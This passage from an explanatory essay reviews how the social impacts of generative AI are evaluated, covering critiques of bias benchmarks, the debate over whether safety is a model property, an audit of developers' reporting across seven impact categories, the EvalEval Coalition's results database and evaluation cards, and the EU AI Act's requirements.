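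Newer tests involve different trade-offs. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) draws 12,000 items from Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French or German. This keeps the local wording, but the items no longer match across languages, so a difference in scores may come from the posts rather than the language. *StereoTales* (2026) collects open-ended stories from 23 models in ten languages, which is closer to how people use models. But 247 annotators in a single country, the United Kingdom, judged the associations from all ten languages. Solaiman and her co-authors similarly warned in 2023 that evaluations of cultural values may reflect the values of the people who design them.

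They also admitted that the scoring tools are unreliable. Toxicity software tends to flag harmless sentences that mention a minority and to miss coded insults. A low score also doesn't prove that the bias is gone. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that looked unbiased on explicit tests still had biased associations.

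In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) trace many such problems to AI researchers' tendency to build tests without first explicitly defining what they want to measure. Social scientists who want to measure something abstract, such as democracy, first write a definition that links it to things they can observe, and only then choose annotators and a scoring rule. Two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, went almost straight from a loose idea of stereotyping to a test, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A written definition also lets outsiders object before the test exists. For example, people with disabilities might point out that a list of demeaning language should include calling them "inspirational".

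SHADES does better in this respect because its creators adopted a published definition and settled hard cases by discussion. But its bias score is a difference in probability between two sentences. It would take another study to learn whether a model that scores 0.4 gives women worse career advice than one that scores 0.1.

Wallach and colleagues raise a harder problem for any test of a base system. A measurement that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so evaluators must check it again each time, and a base system has no context to check it against. A developer can solve part of this problem by specifying a context. For example, it could test the new model on a sample of requests that people sent to its previous model, and limit its claims to those requests. An established company could do this easily, but a laboratory releasing its first model would have to guess what people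 will ask.

### Jobs, and the people in between

No test of a model alone can show what it will do to employment. The framework suggests comparing the model's work with people's, and measuring how much workers earn per minute when they use it for a task. Suppose a study finds that translators work twice as fast with the model. An agency with ten translators then needs only five if demand stays the same, all ten if lower prices double demand, and fifteen if they triple it. The study's result is the same in each case. Solaiman and her co-authors accept that the long-term effect depends on what industries decide, and they propose tracking unemployment and wages. They also concede that few case studies support their whole list for people and society.

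Between a model's test scores and the labour market there are people using the system, and a developer can study some of them early. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, make this a layer of its own. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, distinguish three layers and illustrate them with misinformation:

- **Capability:** does the system tend to produce false statements?
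- **Human interaction:** do people who read those statements in a particular application believe them?
- **Systemic impact:** does public trust in shared sources of information change?

Solaiman and her coauthors call capability tests "critical, but insufficient", because whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the system and for what. Yet most of the evaluations they could find by October 2023 were capability tests, and even these had thin coverage. Of the 83 evaluations they counted for representational harms, such as stereotyping, 60 were limited to text, and about one in six dealt with binary gender and occupation.

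Solaiman and her co-authors agree that base measurements give only narrow insight without context. But the three layers reveal a weakness in the framework's two lists. The second list puts an experiment with a few hundred readers in the same broad class as a change in national wages, even though a developer can run the experiment before release. The Cornell surveys of GPT-2's news stories were such an experiment.

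One could defend the framework on the grounds that a base model has no particular users to recruit and that, as Weidinger and colleagues themselves note, real use often departs from what designers intended. This is a good reason to distrust early trials of a specific product, but less of a reason to distrust experiments on general tendencies, such as whether people believe a confident answer more than a hesitant one. For the systemic layer, Weidinger and colleagues recommend forecasts, pilot studies and staged release, of which only forecasts need no outside users.

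### Misuse and the phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that most questions about AI safety can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email that tells someone a project deadline is close and asks them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, such as in the scanners that check incoming mail. Because some misuse is always possible, they also argue that testers who attack a model before release should aim to give early warning of new capabilities.

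The argument is convincing for phishing, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias and toxicity. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children or copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Most of the framework's seven base categories don't concern misuse, and memorisation is among the things evaluators are meant to measure. The objection therefore applies mainly to the societal list, where misuse depends on people the developer doesn't know.

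Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either do not help. Testing a model is also useful for showing what it cannot do. If it cannot write intelligible Bangla, that rules out a whole class of uses, good and bad, in every setting, whereas its ability to write a persuasive email is little evidence of harm. A finding of inability holds only until somebody fine-tunes the model, so it is more dependable for a system behind an API than for weights anyone can download.

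### From scores to a decision

The framework is less helpful for deciding whether to release a model, even after a developer has run every test in it. Its focus on active, measurable harms keeps evaluations grounded in evidence but leaves out benefits. A model that handles Marathi poorly might still be the best source of medical information for someone with no doctor nearby, and a developer that counted only its errors would overlook that. The framework also gives little attention to harms that nobody has yet observed, which may be why it treats tests for help with biological weapons as marginal.

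The framework recommends giving all categories equal importance. This makes sense for choosing what to measure, because developers might otherwise measure whatever is easy to measure and makes their model look good. But it does not help them decide what to do when improving one category damages another. For example, a stricter filter may lower a model's toxicity score but make the model worse for speakers of a minority dialect. Developers would still have to decide how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce the other. Gohar and Talat list what to prioritise, and how to deal with conflicting values, among the questions that remain open.

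Solaiman and her co-authors write that an evaluation cannot justify a use that violates people's rights. A system that identifies protesters equally well in every ethnic group would pass a test of disparate performance, but a government could still use it to suppress protest.

The framework also sets no threshold for withholding or delaying a model, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst group or a limit on how much personal data the model may leak. One could fairly reply that the right limit depends on the use, because an error rate that is tolerable in a poetry generator would be dangerous in a pharmacy. But a developer releasing a base model has to decide before it knows the use. It could at least publish beforehand which results would make it wait, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-2. Otherwise two developers could get the same scores on the same tests, make opposite decisions, and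 both truthfully claim to have followed the framework.

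## What developers and outsiders have evaluated

If a company releases a model with a report that leaves out carbon emissions, outsiders can rarely tell why, because they see only what the company chose to publish. There may be no good way to measure the emissions, the company may have been able to measure them but didn't, or it may have measured them and kept the result private.

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, with Solaiman as senior author, collected what developers and outsiders had published on the 2023 framework's seven categories for base systems. They found 186 release reports, from 2018 to 2025, and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public rankings of models. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources. Developers wrote the other 37, and in 20 of those they tested rivals' models as well as their own. The November 2025 preprint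 included 183 of the later sources, and the team added the rest for the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each source for how much detail it gave on a category:

- **0:** nothing about the category.
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "we check for" a problem.
- **2:** a concrete result, with little about the method.
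- **3:** enough detail to understand the evaluation or repeat it.

Evaluations by a model's own developer (first-party) averaged 0.77, while those by anyone else (third-party) averaged 2.64. Half of the release reports covered hateful, violent or culturally sensitive content, about a third covered bias, and 17% covered privacy. Of the 186 release reports, 15 (8%) mentioned the workers who label data and moderate content, and no outside source in the dataset covered them.

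| Developer (number of models) | Bias | Disparate performance | Environmental costs | Labour | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (15) | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta (8) | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI (17) | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic (9) | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Hugging Face (5) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
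| Mistral (11) | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| xAI (3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hugging Face, whose staff co-led the framework, scored lower on it than OpenAI or Anthropic. Either it did not run most of these evaluations on its own models or it did not publish the results. The low score suggests that the authors who work there did not score their employer leniently. Reports on open models included more detail about financial costs, and probably about environmental costs, but not clearly more about bias or disparate performance.

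### A decline with exceptions

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The average of their quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models, fell from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in the first nine months of 2025 for environmental costs, and from 0.94 to 0.57 for bias. Some of this decline could come from newer developers that never reported much, so comparing successive models from the same company is a better test. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest model in the sample. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

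Meta did not cut back on everything, however. Its eight models averaged 2.75 for environmental costs, which is possible only if each scored at least 1. The bias score across all developers also rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last three months of the study, though only 11 models came out in that time.

### How much of the gap is silence

The averages of 0.77 and 2.64 are not directly comparable because the team selected the two groups of sources differently. It included release reports because they accompanied a new model, and each report scores zero in every category it omits. The team found outside sources by searching for evaluations of topics such as bias and privacy, so these sources nearly always contain something to score. It also kept only peer-reviewed work from its searches for papers, and peer reviewers expect authors to describe their methods, which earns a 3.

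The study's own tables allow a rough correction. Seven categories for 186 release reports make 1,302 scores, of which 873 are zero. All 1,302 average about 0.56, which is lower than 0.77 because the higher figure apparently includes studies that developers published later. The 429 scores above zero therefore average

0.56 × 1,302 / 429 ≈ 1.70.

Leaving out the cases where developers reported nothing narrows their gap with outsiders from 2.08 points to 0.94, so those cases account for slightly more than half of it. A similar calculation puts the average for developers' later studies at a little over 2. Developers evidently give much more detail when they set out to publish an evaluation than when they announce a model.

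When developers don't publish results, that still matters to someone deciding whether to use a model. The 0.56 is a fair measure of what the public can learn on release day, but a poor measure of how carefully developers evaluate. Developers publish some results later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without any report and published fairness results a year and a half afterwards.

In the outsiders' average, a paper that tests thirty models counts thirty times, and just over half of all outside scores concern sensitive content. A high average therefore does not mean that outsiders have examined any particular model thoroughly.

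Two people independently scored the same 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them, so the scoring was fairly consistent. But the scores measured how much detail was reported, so a bad test could score well if it was fully documented, and a model with enormous emissions would score 3 if they were carefully explained. The choice of categories also matters, because several authors had helped to write the framework. They left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons, so developers got no credit for that work. The authors also disclose that members of their group had contributed to some of the models and evaluations they scored.

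### Why developers leave things out

The team interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025 about why companies report so little. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. They gave several kinds of reason:

- **Methods:** one university researcher said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it.
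- **Politics:** a model designer at an American company said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate.
- **Reputation:** an evaluator at another company said that firms do not report environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".
- **Business:** the same model designer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

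Concern for reputation can also encourage evaluation. Interviewees thought companies test for toxic output because offensive answers embarrass them, while uneven performance between groups attracts less attention.

These explanations are plausible, but they are not independent evidence that reporting declined, because the interviewers found people through their own contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for reasons. The interviewers also asked whether companies had run evaluations they did not publish, which is the question outsiders most need answered, but the paper does not report how many said yes.

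Reuel and colleagues attribute developers' silence on privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods. They attribute the decline in reporting on environmental impact to changed priorities, since developers had reported it before. The first explanation is less convincing, at least for labour. They list three published standards for judging the conditions of data workers, and a company needs no new method to state how many people it hired, in which countries and at what pay.

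Outsiders cannot fill this gap because the developer holds the records of training data, computing, costs and labour. Even developers sometimes lack the information they need. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power will not reveal their data centre's postcode, which leaves the carbon intensity of its electricity uncertain.

### Every Eval Ever

The audit was a project of the EvalEval Coalition, short for "evaluating evaluations". Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, according to its own page. In 2026 it built two tools for handling already published results.

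The first, Every Eval Ever, is a shared format for test results and a public database of them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for it with Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has two published scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different software.

Each record in the database describes one run of a test. It lists who ran the test, whether they developed the model, how they accessed it, and which settings they used. It also shows whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 would be good on a toxicity test but poor on a coding test. Programs convert results from three common testing tools into this format. Contributors can leave out details they do not know, and the database keeps both results when two conflict.

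A record can also include every question and answer, which makes it possible to find some errors that the score alone would not reveal. The team reran three models on 14 tests and compared the answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the model Pythia scored zero in the official record because its answers were blank. In the rerun, it produced answers and scored low but above zero.

By mid-2026 the database held about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Repeating the tests could cost up to $370,000, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of entries lacked the name of the service that ran the model, and the choice of service can affect the score. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested models.

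### Evaluation Cards

The second tool is a website built on this database, with versions for researchers and for general readers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe how it combines the results with information about each model and each test. For every result it tries to answer four questions:

- **Reproducibility:** does the record give the basic settings that someone would need to run the test again?
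- **Completeness:** how many of 28 items of information about the test are available?
- **Provenance:** did the developer or an outsider report the result?
- **Comparability:** do different reports of the same model on the same test disagree by more than 5%, and did their settings differ?

In June 2026 the site covered 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The site had nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a test, and for 98.2% of them only one organisation had reported a result. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairings. For those, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

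Another headline figure is that the median test had only 10.7% of the 28 items, or three of them. This low median mostly reflects how many tests the coalition had yet to describe, rather than how badly their creators had documented them. The site takes most of the items from descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and data pages, and only 211 of the 635 tests had such a description. Among the tests reported for GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93% and the rest 11%.

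Comparisons between reports also depend on matching test names correctly, because the same test can have different names in different sources. The software correctly matched 77.4% of the names in a check of 200, so some reports that appear to disagree may be describing different tests.

The website's guide, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, describes every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". This goes too far, since a detail may be missing simply because nobody recorded it, a possibility Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

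Both tools make published results easier to check, but they do little for the categories where developers publish least. They are built around test scores, which don't measure things like content moderators' wages. When it launched, the coalition's program for copying results to Hugging Face's model pages handled four tests, all of knowledge, reasoning or mathematics. A developer can also hide results on its own model's page, although the full record stays in the database. In September 2026 the coalition described further work with the UK's AI Security Institute in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026).

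### Whether the law requires any of this

No rule in force in late 2026 appears to require developers to evaluate all seven categories before release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risk", which it defines to include serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. It also requires most developers of general-purpose models to document energy use, though for regulators rather than the public. But the Act does not specifically require them to measure stereotypes, compare performance across dialects or report what data workers earn. A developer could plausibly argue that it had met the evaluation requirement by testing mainly for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

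In the 2025 audit, Reuel and colleagues call for governments to make developers disclose more and to protect those that report problems in good faith. Developers need this protection because publishing a bad result currently makes a company look worse than publishing nothing. Key AI companies have voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). This access could help evaluators assess emissions or labour conditions, but only if they ask for those records and are allowed to publish what they find.
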